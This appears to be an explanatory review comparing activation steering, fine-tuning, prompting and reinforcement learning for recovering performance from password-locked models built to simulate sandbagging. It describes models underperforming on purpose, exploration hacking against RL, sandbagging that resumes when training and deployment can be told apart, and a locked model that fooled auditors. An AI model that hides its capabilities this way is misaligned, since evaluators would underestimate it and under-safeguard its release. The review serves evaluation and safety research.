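# Activation steering compared with fine-tuning for recovering password-locked performance

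## What is a password-locked model, and how is recovered performance measured?

A password-locked model is a language model that researchers have trained to do well on some task when its prompt contains a particular string, the password, and badly otherwise. Researchers use these models to test elicitation, which is any attempt to bring out a capability that a model has but does not show. An evaluator can try better prompts, train the model further on good answers (fine-tuning), or leave the weights unchanged and alter the values the model computes as it runs (activation steering).

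Researchers dispute whether steering can do what fine-tuning does. The dispute goes back to *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning elicits hidden capability and that steering by adding a vector fails, according to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Le and colleagues claim that another form of steering matches fine-tuning, at least on multiple-choice questions. Their evidence is mostly a percentage of "recovered" performance on locks that researchers built themselves, so a reader needs to know how the locks are built and what the percentage measures.

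### Why hide a capability on purpose

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If a model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on an evaluation despite having the capability, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. In evaluation scores, sandbagging looks much like an inability to do the task. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as strategic, context-dependent suppression of a capability and distinguishes it from both inability and refusal on safety grounds.

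*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a model could come to underperform on evaluations. The model might hide dangerous capabilities for strategic reasons, or a bad actor might train it to fool its evaluators. It could also happen by accident. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge with a shallow unlearning method that only hides it, or may train a model not to refuse explicitly and find that it quietly underperforms instead.

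A natural case of sandbagging would be a poor test of an elicitation method, because nobody would know the model's true score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which introduced these locks, distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. It is therefore very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried. There are also few known natural examples of hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore insert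 the hidden capability themselves, so that the password is a prompt that certainly works. They then test whether an elicitation method gets the same performance without the password.

### Building a lock

Researchers usually password-lock a model with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. The training data pair good answers with prompts that contain the password, and bad answers with prompts that don't.

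In the original method, the bad answers come from a weaker model. For code generation, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, when the prompt lacked the password. They first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. Their default password, placed before and after the problem, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A fifth of the prompts paired with weak answers had no password, and the rest had a decoy, such as a remark about swordfish or a few chess moves, presumably so that the model would not treat any odd sentence as the password.

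Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use a simpler method for multiple-choice science questions. They turn each of 240 questions into two training examples, one with the password and the correct letter, and one with no password and a wrong letter. They train for three passes over this set with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to some of them. They use a locked model in their experiments only if its accuracy on held-out questions is at least 0.2 higher with the password than without it.

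A password can be a formatting detail rather than a phrase. One of Taylor and colleagues' models, code-named Oak, performs at full strength on hacking exercises when the description of its tools is indented by two spaces, and underperforms when it is indented by the usual four. They count a lock as valid only if the password raises accuracy by at least ten percentage points on some task, the rise is statistically significant, and the password contains no help with the task.

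### Wrong answers and weak answers

The two recipes produce quite different models, though the literature uses one name for both. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right about 25% of the time. Many of the locked models that Tan and colleagues trained to give wrong letters score between 0% and 4% without the password. To avoid the right answer so consistently, a model must have computed it, or at least have some internal signal of which letter it is. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this principle from symptom validity tests, in which respondents who score well below chance on forced-choice questions reveal that they know the answers.

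So a wrong-answer lock is easy to spot, and in a sense the model already uses its knowledge while locked. This isn't true of every underperforming model. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an earlier pilot by Cacioli in which small models were told to sandbag. Accuracy did not fall significantly below chance in any of the pilot's 12 cells. Larger models given blunter instructions can score significantly below chance. Tan and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give wrong answers, and it scored 2%.

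Taylor and colleagues report that sandbagging was harder to detect when they trained a model to imitate a real weaker model than when they trained it on the outputs of a model told to underperform. Besides Oak, they built Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reproduce the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one unless the prompt contains the password, a string of reserved tokens. One question asks how many musical instruments are in a list that includes five trombones. Cedar gives the correct answer, 11, with the password. Without it, Cedar answers 8 after a plausible-looking count, and the real small model answers 6. A separate team of auditors, who did not know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to examine five models without training them. They concluded that Cedar was the only one that should be deployed.

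Success in eliciting performance from wrong-answer locks may not carry over to locks that imitate a weaker model. In a wrong-answer lock, an edit may only need to stop the model from avoiding an answer it already has. A model that imitates a weaker one may never compute the strong answer while locked, so an edit would have to restart the whole process that leads to it. This explanation is conjectural. Most of the multiple-choice evidence for steering comes from wrong-answer locks. Le and colleagues also test code-writing locks, whose locked behaviour imitates a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

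### Computing recovery

Call the model's accuracy with the password its unlocked accuracy and its accuracy without the password its locked accuracy. The gap is the first minus the second. An elicitation technique acts on the model in its locked condition, and its score is the share of the gap that it closes:

recovery = (accuracy after the technique − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy)

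A recovery of 0 means nothing changed, and a recovery of 1 (or 100%) means the model does as well without the password as with it.

In one of Tan and colleagues' Mistral-7B locks, the model's accuracy is 0.83 unlocked and 0.03 locked, a gap of 0.80. They edit the model's residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to, and report a recovery of 0.85, meaning that the edit closes 85% of the gap. The edited model therefore answers 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71, or about 71%, of the questions correctly. An evaluator who had only this score would underestimate the model's unlocked accuracy by 12 percentage points.

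The ratio is stable here because the gap is large. When the gap is small, a difference of a few questions can change the ratio dramatically. Tan and colleagues tested a password-locked Llama-3-8B hardened by circuit breaking, which is further training meant to resist elicitation. On OpenBookQA, a second set of science questions on which they had not trained the model, the gap was only 0.05 and the recovery was −2.40. This makes no sense as a percentage, but it corresponds to a fall in accuracy of 2.40 × 0.05 = 0.12, or 12 questions out of 100. On the original questions, the same model had a gap of 0.37 and a recovery of −0.05, a loss of about two questions out of 100.

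| Model and task | Source | Gap | Recovery | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, wrong-answer lock | Tan and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.68 |
| CodeLlama-7B, weak-imitation code lock | Le and colleagues | 0.24 | 1.05 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, told to answer wrongly | Le and colleagues | 0.04 | 1.00 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit-broken lock, OpenBookQA | Tan and colleagues | 0.05 | −2.40 | −0.12 |

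The third row is the more misleading one, because its recovery of 100% represents only four questions in a hundred. The model had barely obeyed the instruction to fail, so there was almost nothing to recover. Sampling error alone makes recovery figures useless when the gap is this small. An accuracy of around 0.7 on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 0.05. Dividing that by the gap gives an error in the recovery of about 0.06 when the gap is 0.80, but about 0.9 when the gap is 0.05. Tan and colleagues say that the −2.40 is not meaningful, and they report medians, which one extreme value barely affects. The mean recovery of the five Llama runs in that group would be −0.54 with the −2.40 included and −0.08 without it.

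Even when the gap is large, guessing can look like partial recovery. An edit that only scrambled the Mistral model's choice of letter would make it score about 0.25, for a recovery of (0.25 − 0.03) / 0.80, or 0.28, without eliciting any knowledge. This problem affects wrong-answer locks but not locks that already hold accuracy near chance. Guessing cannot explain recoveries above 0.9, and Le and colleagues also report that edits along a random direction recover roughly nothing on their eleven password-locked models. But a recovery of 0.2 or 0.3 on a wrong-answer lock is weak evidence that an edit elicited knowledge.

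A recovery of 1 can also mislead, because it means the model has regained its own unlocked accuracy, which may be lower than its accuracy before it was locked. The circuit-broken Llama lock above reached only 0.59 with its password on the original questions, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for its four sister runs, so full recovery would still have meant a rather poor model. The formula doesn't distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it, either. This matters mostly for fine-tuning, since Taylor and colleagues found that training on correct demonstrations sometimes raised the scores of models that had no hidden ability.

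### What counts as a correct answer

Measured recovery also depends on how researchers score the answers. Tan and colleagues use forced-choice scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the answer letter it assigns the highest score counts as its answer. This method takes little compute and always yields an answer, even from a model that an edit has left unable to write a sentence.

Forced-choice scoring can overstate recovery. Le and colleagues tested their edit on a circuit-broken lock released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and it recovered 89% of the gap by forced-choice scoring. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery was only 35% counting just the coherent answers. The two scoring methods agreed on ordinary password locks, which gives some reassurance about the forced-choice figures for those locks. Code-writing locks avoid the problem because researchers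 run the model's program and check whether it passes the tests.

### How good a stand-in is a lock?

A model trained to be password-locked is a model organism, meaning that researchers deliberately gave it a bad behaviour in order to study it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it may differ from a model that comes to hide a capability by itself. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule of answering well if the password is present and badly if it is not, whereas a model that sandbags for other reasons might respond to its context in much more complicated ways. In most of their tasks, they also trained the strong behaviour into the model before hiding it, which may make it easier to recover than a naturally hidden capability. A related concern is that a lock may be superficial if it is fine-tuned onto a finished model. To test this, they trained tiny models from scratch in the locked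 state and found that these could also be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data.

The simplicity of the rule is probably the most serious of these differences for steering. A steering vector comes from comparing activations in two conditions, and a password supplies two conditions that differ by one string. Le and colleagues concede that such a switch makes a clean linear difference "almost guaranteed by construction". To avoid this, they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and varied the wording of that suggestion during training. This removes the fixed password, but the researchers still chose the behaviour and rewarded it.

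Taylor and colleagues think that full performance may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals they have acquired or through reasoning in context. A model that decides to sandbag through reasoning might resist elicitation while it is happening. But it might also be easier to detect, because it might write its reasoning where a monitor can read it, which a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to do.

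## How much do fine-tuning and prompting recover?

Fine-tuning has the best record of any method against password locks, so it is the baseline for judging steering. If an evaluator has correct demonstrations of the task, fine-tuning usually recovers nearly all of the hidden performance, sometimes from a single example. It does worse when the demonstrations are poor or come from the wrong task. Prompting takes much less compute and requires no access to the weights, but its results vary widely from one lock to another.

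### Training on correct answers

Greenblatt and colleagues obtained the original result with locked 7-billion-parameter models on four tasks. Three require a long written answer: writing a program, solving a competition mathematics problem step by step, and explaining the mistake in a faulty program. The fourth is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, which the models answered with only a letter, without reasoning. They used separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing. For code and mathematics, they took demonstrations from GPT-4 rather than from the model that supplied the good answers during locking, because an evaluator wouldn't normally know which style of answer a locked model can most easily reproduce.

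On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because a full written answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. This matters to the dispute over steering because most of the evidence for steering comes from multiple-choice questions, where fine-tuning is least efficient.

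Training on one demonstration still takes many passes through it. The researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes, and reported results for whichever number gave the highest average score on the test problems. Selecting on the test problems probably makes the results look slightly better than an evaluator could expect on new problems.

Code critique was the only long-answer task where fine-tuning never restored the performance that the password gave, however many demonstrations the researchers used. They had used reinforcement learning to produce the strong critiques in the locking data, and these were better than any the model learned to write from the reference critiques used as demonstrations. When they trained the locked model on the strong critiques instead, it came very close to its unlocked score. How much performance fine-tuning can recover therefore depends on the demonstrations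 as well as on the lock.

The form of the trigger mattered little. In one variation, the model solved problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different mathematical notation. A few good solutions in Spanish were enough to unlock it, although the locking data included none.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing exercise of December 2025 tested fine-tuning on larger models with better disguised locks. One of them, Cedar, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitates a smaller one. After its auditors failed to catch it, Taylor and colleagues gave them another 80 person-hours and permission to train it. For each evaluation, the auditors took one problem that Cedar struggled with and a correct transcript from a stronger model (Claude Opus). They fine-tuned Cedar on this transcript for many passes and kept the version with the largest gain. On every evaluation, Cedar scored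 higher after fine-tuning than it had when unlocked with the password, and the auditors correctly concluded that the model was sandbagging.

They ran out of time before training Oak, the other locked model, on the hacking exercises where it underperforms. The researchers did this afterwards and saw a gain of about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was about 2.7 times as large. The training must therefore have done more than undo the lock. It may have taught Oak something about using the tools, or elicited ability that the original Llama model doesn't show by default either. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know the highest score Oak can reach, but one who used the gain to estimate how much Oak was hiding would overestimate it by a factor of nearly three.

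A model that sandbags for its own reasons might need more demonstrations than a password-locked model. In a post about the password-locking experiments, Roger and Greenblatt note that a locked model has trained on real examples of the good behaviour, whereas a sandbagging model may have to work out for itself what a good answer looks like. They also think the sandbagging model could need fewer demonstrations, since more capable models generally learn from fewer examples.

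### Weak demonstrations

Correct demonstrations are hardest to get for the capabilities that evaluators most want to measure. If no other available model or person can do a task, nobody can write a correct example. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by training their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often gets the problems wrong. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B, probably because its errors were hard to imitate exactly. But they often remained far below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations of the same quality did not fix this. The researchers point out that Anthropic had elicited dangerous capabilities from Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from that evaluation.

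Training the locked models on answers from the weak model that the lock imitates slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, although it should have had no effect because the locked models already answered that way. The increase was small and can't explain the main results, but it suggests that further training can weaken a lock somewhat even when the training data contain no strong answers.

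Ryd and colleagues tested weak supervision on a much larger model, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers, in up to 90% of cases, when its system prompt tells it to. This differs from a password lock because an instruction triggers the bad behaviour, and the model answers well without it. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming contests. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, recovered 85% to 94% of performance. With answers from the even weaker Llama-3.1-8B, recovery on mathematics fell to 40%. Ten verified correct answers were enough to recover 83% to 99%, which fits the earlier finding that a few good demonstrations recover more than many poor ones.

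### Demonstrations of a different task

An evaluator might have good demonstrations for some tasks but not for the one that matters. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as geometry, and tested them on the others. This usually recovered as much performance as training on all domains together, although on MMLU the result depended on the training domain. Recovery also transferred between programming and mathematics, and between domains with different passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving the correct answer is a more salient concept to the model than giving the correct answer in biology, so training that restores correct answers in biology tends to restore them in general.

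Taylor and colleagues found that how much performance training recovers depends on how widely the model sandbags. Cedar underperforms on many tasks. Training it on one transcript of a graduate-level science question raised its score by 17 percentage points on the hacking exercises and by 41 on tic-tac-toe, where it reached 100%. Only training on tic-tac-toe didn't transfer to other tasks. Oak underperforms only on the hacking exercises. Training it on a general reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but didn't change its hacking score.

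The results probably differ because Oak was not designed to underperform on the training tasks, so training had no lock to undo. In the earlier experiments, the single training domain was locked, even when its password differed from the others. A model that sandbags only on dangerous tasks would resemble Oak, so an evaluator who can only write demonstrations of harmless tasks may not be able to recover its hidden performance.

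The auditors also tried anti-refusal training, in which a model learns to comply with harmful requests, hoping to remove a general tendency to hold back. Refusals dropped to nearly zero, but scores did not improve on any of the models, and on most tasks they got significantly worse. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work, including the 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, used this kind of training successfully against locked models, but they note that the training data was often much closer to the evaluation. The earlier gains may therefore have come from practice on similar questions rather than from removing refusals.

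### Rewards without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning (RL) only requires someone to recognise a good answer, not write one. Greenblatt and colleagues used two simple forms, each starting from the locked model without its password. In each round of expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 attempts before the next round. In iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model writes two solutions to each problem, and training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Fifty rounds of expert iteration involve grading 32,000 solutions, so this approach needs far more data than fine-tuning on demonstrations, although a program can do the grading if the task is to write code.

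Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critique. They did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. They failed completely on a model that produced random tokens without its password. The researchers caution that even their weak models had first learned to imitate the strong ones, so they still produced some good answers for RL to reinforce, and that there might be fewer in a real case.

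Roger and Greenblatt describe how a model could deliberately stop RL from recovering a behaviour, which is known as exploration hacking. If the model gives almost no probability to the good behaviour, the behaviour never appears in the samples, so RL has nothing to reward. Exploration hacking would not work against fine-tuning on demonstrations, which directly raises the probability of the good answer even if the model would never have produced it.

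RL alone almost always failed in the experiments by Ryd and colleagues, as The Decoder reports. A weak supervisor graded the answers instead of an automatic correctness check, and the model learned to write wrong answers that the grader found convincing. RL on the ten verified problems failed because the model never tried the right answers. Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers before applying RL recovered 88% to 99%, even with the weaker supervisor. The fine-tuning seems to have broken the model's habit of answering wrongly, so that RL had some correct answers to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale, where a few mediocre demonstrations before RL often led to high scores in fewer steps.

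The combined method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave their model cues that distinguished the two, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science, according to The Decoder. In some runs, the RL stage partly reversed the first stage's gains because the model learned to answer correctly in training and continued to sandbag elsewhere. Fine-tuning tests on password-locked models don't address this problem, since those models follow a fixed rule and don't act to preserve it.

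### Gains in models with nothing to hide

Models that aren't sandbagging can also improve after training on one demonstration. Taylor and colleagues tested this by including three benign models in the exercise. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on the graduate-level science questions, and the auditors continued to believe wrongly that it was sandbagging. An ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which the auditors had as a trusted reference, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. It gained the same amount on these tasks after training on a single programming problem, so transfer from one task to another isn't a sign of sandbagging either. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe because the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

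Some of these gains probably reflect ordinary under-elicitation, where a model's default behaviour doesn't fully show its ability. Keeping the training pass with the largest gain also raises every model's figure. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly in this phase, up from one before they could train. They would have done better with time to train on the hacking exercises, but some of the false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

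Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers routinely train models on the evaluation task, without first checking whether a model is hiding anything. They say this isn't practical in some cases. There may be nobody who can write a good example answer to an open-ended research task, and demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through problems.

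### Prompting

Prompting was the auditors' main method in the first phase of the exercise, and it misled them. They added solved examples to the prompt and tried sixteen system prompts. Some of these, such as Bible verses and instructions to underperform, should not have helped a benign model, so the auditors thought a gain from them would suggest sandbagging. But benign models often gained at least as much as the sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less than two of the benign models. On Oak's hacking exercises, prompting raised the score by 8 percentage points, more than half of the 13 points that its password gives. The auditors correctly took this as evidence of sandbagging, but the same reasoning had led them to wrongly accuse all three benign models.

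Prompting does surprisingly well on other locks. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two prompting methods and two kinds of fine-tuning on locked Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, which had learned to give wrong answers without the password. Five-shot prompting puts five correctly answered questions before the one the model must answer. A prefill supplies the first words of the model's answer, here a short phrase that commits it to a correct answer. Each lock has two versions, one built on a base model and one on a model trained to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent without the password.

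| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five-shot | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Niyigaba and colleagues don't give the accuracy of these models before elicitation or with the password, so we can't calculate how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered. Scores in the high twenties are barely above guessing and so are weak evidence that a method elicited anything. By that standard, both prompting methods clearly worked on the ordinary password locks, but only the prefill worked on the circuit-broken locks, and only on the base model.

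Prompts without the password can still work because a lock is a rule that the model has learned from a limited range of examples, and it may not apply reliably to prompts that look different from all of them. In a simple wrong-answer lock, every training example without a password is a question followed immediately by a wrong letter. Putting five solved questions before the prompt creates a pattern of correct answers that the model tends somewhat to continue, and this competes with what it learned during locking. A prefill makes the model continue an answer that begins with a promise to be correct, which the locking examples never included. Niyigaba and colleagues similarly justify the prefill by saying that a partly written response can override an instruction to underperform. It probably also helps that a model trained to give wrong answers has some internal signal of the right one.

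This account is partly conjecture, but it fits the locks that resist prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues put a correctly answered example in every prompt when they locked their MMLU model, so that it learned to answer badly even after seeing a good answer. They report that few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough on MMLU, whereas fine-tuning usually closed the gap. Cedar's makers trained it on mathematics problems and large collections of chat and web text, which left few kinds of prompt uncovered. Cedar imitates a weaker model, so it may also have no correct answer that a prompt could elicit. The success of prompting on a lock may therefore be better evidence of how thoroughly its makers trained it than of how well prompting works in general. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their own models poorly suited to testing jailbreaks because they made no special effort to harden them.

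Prompting also had inconsistent effects on models that had only been told to sandbag. In tests on MMLU by Niyigaba and colleagues, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from about 27% to 73%. They lowered Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%, perhaps because they made it clearer which answers to avoid.

### When fine-tuning falls short

The most surprising result in the table is that fine-tuning does worse than prompting on the ordinary password locks. Fine-tuning all the weights of the base model gave an average of 28%, though runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials. The low average appears to contradict the earlier results, and it is odd that the same method reached 58% on the circuit-broken version, which is meant to be harder to unlock.

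The number of demonstrations probably explains part of fine-tuning's poor scores on the password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main fine-tuning experiments on models told to sandbag, and give no separate number for the locked models. If the number was similar, poor scores would be expected, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples on multiple-choice questions. Results from so few demonstrations can also be unstable. Among the models told to sandbag, fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-32B on four demonstrations gave an average of 64% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With sixteen, the average was 74% and the standard deviation 2 points. Mistral-24B's results also became more consistent, but its average stayed at about 68%.

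A claim that steering matches fine-tuning therefore means little without the number of demonstrations and the type of task. Fine-tuning on four multiple-choice examples is a low standard, and an evaluator might do better with a prefill. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, or on one good transcript of a long-answer task, usually comes close to the full unlocked score, so steering has little room to do better.

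## How is a steering vector built from a locked model and applied to it?

To steer a password-locked model, an evaluator runs it with and without the password and measures the average difference in its activations (the values it computes as it runs). The evaluator then uses that difference to edit the model's activations in runs without the password.

### Where the method comes from

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version called activation addition. Turner and colleagues ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations on an unrelated prompt. At the best layer, adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt raised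 the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

They hoped that such edits would also elicit abilities that prompts miss. They imagined a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It might have the skills to write eloquent mathematics, but nobody in its training data wrote that way, so perhaps no prompt would make such text likely. An edit might activate both skills at once. This was speculation, since their experiments measured topic, sentiment, toxicity and factual recall, but not reasoning. They also left fine-tuning out of their toxicity comparison because they wanted to consider lighter methods. Researchers can use password-locked models to test a narrower version of the idea, in which the edit only has to replace the password.

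A vector from one pair of prompts may reflect peculiarities of those prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues) instead averages the differences over many pairs, and researchers who steer locked models do the same.

### Finding the contrast direction

Tan and colleagues give the locked model each of 40 multiple-choice questions twice, once on its own and once with the password "|DEPLOYMENT-7731|" in front. After every layer, they record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which is a single vector of 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. They use the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so the activation there reflects the whole prompt, as *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) explains. The model also predicts its answer letter at that position.

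At each layer, let U be the average of the 40 unlocked activations and L the average of the 40 locked ones. The contrast direction is the difference between them, divided by its own length:

v = (U − L) / ‖U − L‖

Both sets use the same questions, so most of what the activations encode about the questions' subject matter should cancel out. The answer letters should mostly cancel too if they are spread evenly in both conditions. If a locked model gives the same letter to every question, as one of Tan and colleagues' models did, v may partly push the model away from that letter. It may also include effects of the extra text that are unrelated to the lock.

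Dividing by the length makes v a unit vector. It gives the direction from the locked activations to the unlocked ones but not the distance between them, so the distance has to be set when the edit is made.

Activations must be recorded differently for written answers, because the model makes many choices after the prompt ends. For code, Le and colleagues feed the model finished programs and average its activations over the programs' tokens. They take the unlocked average from correct reference solutions. Unlike the multiple-choice method, which needs no answer key, this method needs worked solutions.

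### Three ways to edit an activation

The coordinate of an activation h is its dot product with the contrast direction v, written h·v and calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Any activation equals its coordinate times v, plus a remainder at right angles to v. Additive steering, deactivation and reference grafting all change the coordinate but not the remainder.

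| Edit | Activation after the edit | Coordinate after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | h + αv | h·v + α |
| Deactivation | h − (h·v)v | 0 |
| Reference grafting | h − (h·v)v + t∗v | t∗ |

Here α is a strength that the experimenter chooses, and t∗ is the average unlocked coordinate, U·v. Deactivation is the special case of grafting in which t∗ is zero. The name "reference grafting" comes from Le and colleagues, but *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) had already used the same kind of edit, under the name affine concept editing, to control whether models refuse requests.

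An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how the edits differ. Suppose the average activation is (1, −2) without the password and (7, 6) with it. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The average locked coordinate is 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1, and the average unlocked coordinate is 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9, so t∗ = 9. Two new questions without the password have activations (2, −4) and (1, 3). For additive steering, α is 10, the distance between the two averages.

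| Edit (invented numbers) | First question | Coordinate | Second question | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −4) | −2 | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Additive steering, α = 10 | (8, 4) | 8 | (7, 11) | 13 |
| Deactivation | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Reference grafting, t∗ = 9 | (8.6, 4.8) | 9 | (4.6, 7.8) | 9 |

Additive steering moves both activations by the same amount, so their coordinates stay 5 apart and the second ends up well past the unlocked average. Grafting moves them by different amounts, 11 and 6, which puts both exactly on that average. Deactivation moves the second activation away from the unlocked average, from 3 to 0, because zero in this example simply lies between the two averages. In real models, zero may lie close to the unlocked average or far from it. Le and colleagues found grafting more reliable than deactivation on password locks.

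To apply an edit, the experimenter runs the model without the password and changes the residual stream at the output of the chosen layer. The later layers then process the edited values as usual.

### What the experimenter has to choose

The formula doesn't determine the right layer, so researchers have to search for it. Tan and colleagues search for a single layer in the upper two thirds of the model, using 20 questions that they don't use to find v or in the final test. With so few questions, chance could change a layer's measured accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the search may sometimes pick a poor layer.

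Le and colleagues edit up to five layers. They start with none and repeatedly add the layer that brings the steered model's answer probabilities closest to those of the unlocked model. This search uses the unlocked model's behaviour but no correct answers. With 23 layers to choose from, which is about typical in their experiments, choosing five takes 23 + 22 + 21 + 20 + 19 = 105 trials, each on a set of training questions.

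Steering requires choosing the token positions at which to record activations and those at which to edit them. Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt, and Rimsky and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt. In the multiple-choice experiments on locked models, both teams record only the last prompt token but edit every position. The edit therefore gives tokens in the middle of a question a coordinate measured at the end of one, although typical values at those two positions may be quite different.

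The strength α matters only for additive steering, because grafting takes t∗ from the unlocked runs. Turner and colleagues found their coefficient by trial. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which tries a grid of strengths on a separate set of examples and keeps the one that gives the best outputs. The fine-tuning methods in that paper's comparison train on the same examples. This matters for fairness, because tuning α on questions with known answers uses those answers, even if building the vector does not.

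A few pairs of runs are enough to find the direction. Le and colleagues tested this on a wrong-answer lock in Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the edited layers fixed. A direction from one pair had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction from the full set of about 40 pairs (1 would mean identical). It recovered 91% of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points over four runs. With five pairs, the cosine was 0.97 and the recovery was 100%. Five pairs were also enough when the same pairs were used to choose the layers.

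### Controls

Any large change to the model's activations might stop it from giving wrong answers, even if the change had nothing to do with the password. To test for this, Le and colleagues make the same kind of edit with a random vector of equal length, which should recover none of the locked performance.

This control is fairly easy to pass. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to v, with a typical cosine of about 0.017, so moving 10 units along it changes the coordinate along v by only about 0.17. If the random edit fails, the disturbance alone wasn't enough, but directions other than v may still work. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) unlocked models along directions that were computed from correct answers and were nearly at right angles to v.

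The researchers also apply the edit to the unlocked model, whose accuracy should stay the same. If it falls, the edit is damaging the model, even if it also unlocks it, and the steered score will underestimate what the model can do. On a code lock built into Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, grafting lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by 22 percentage points when the password was given. The drop was at most 4 points on three models specialised for code.

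Grafting has an advantage in this test because it sets the coordinate to the unlocked average, which barely moves a typical unlocked activation at the last token. In the invented example, grafting would leave an unlocked activation with a coordinate of 9 unchanged, but additive steering with α = 10 would raise its coordinate to 19.

### How this differs from changing the weights

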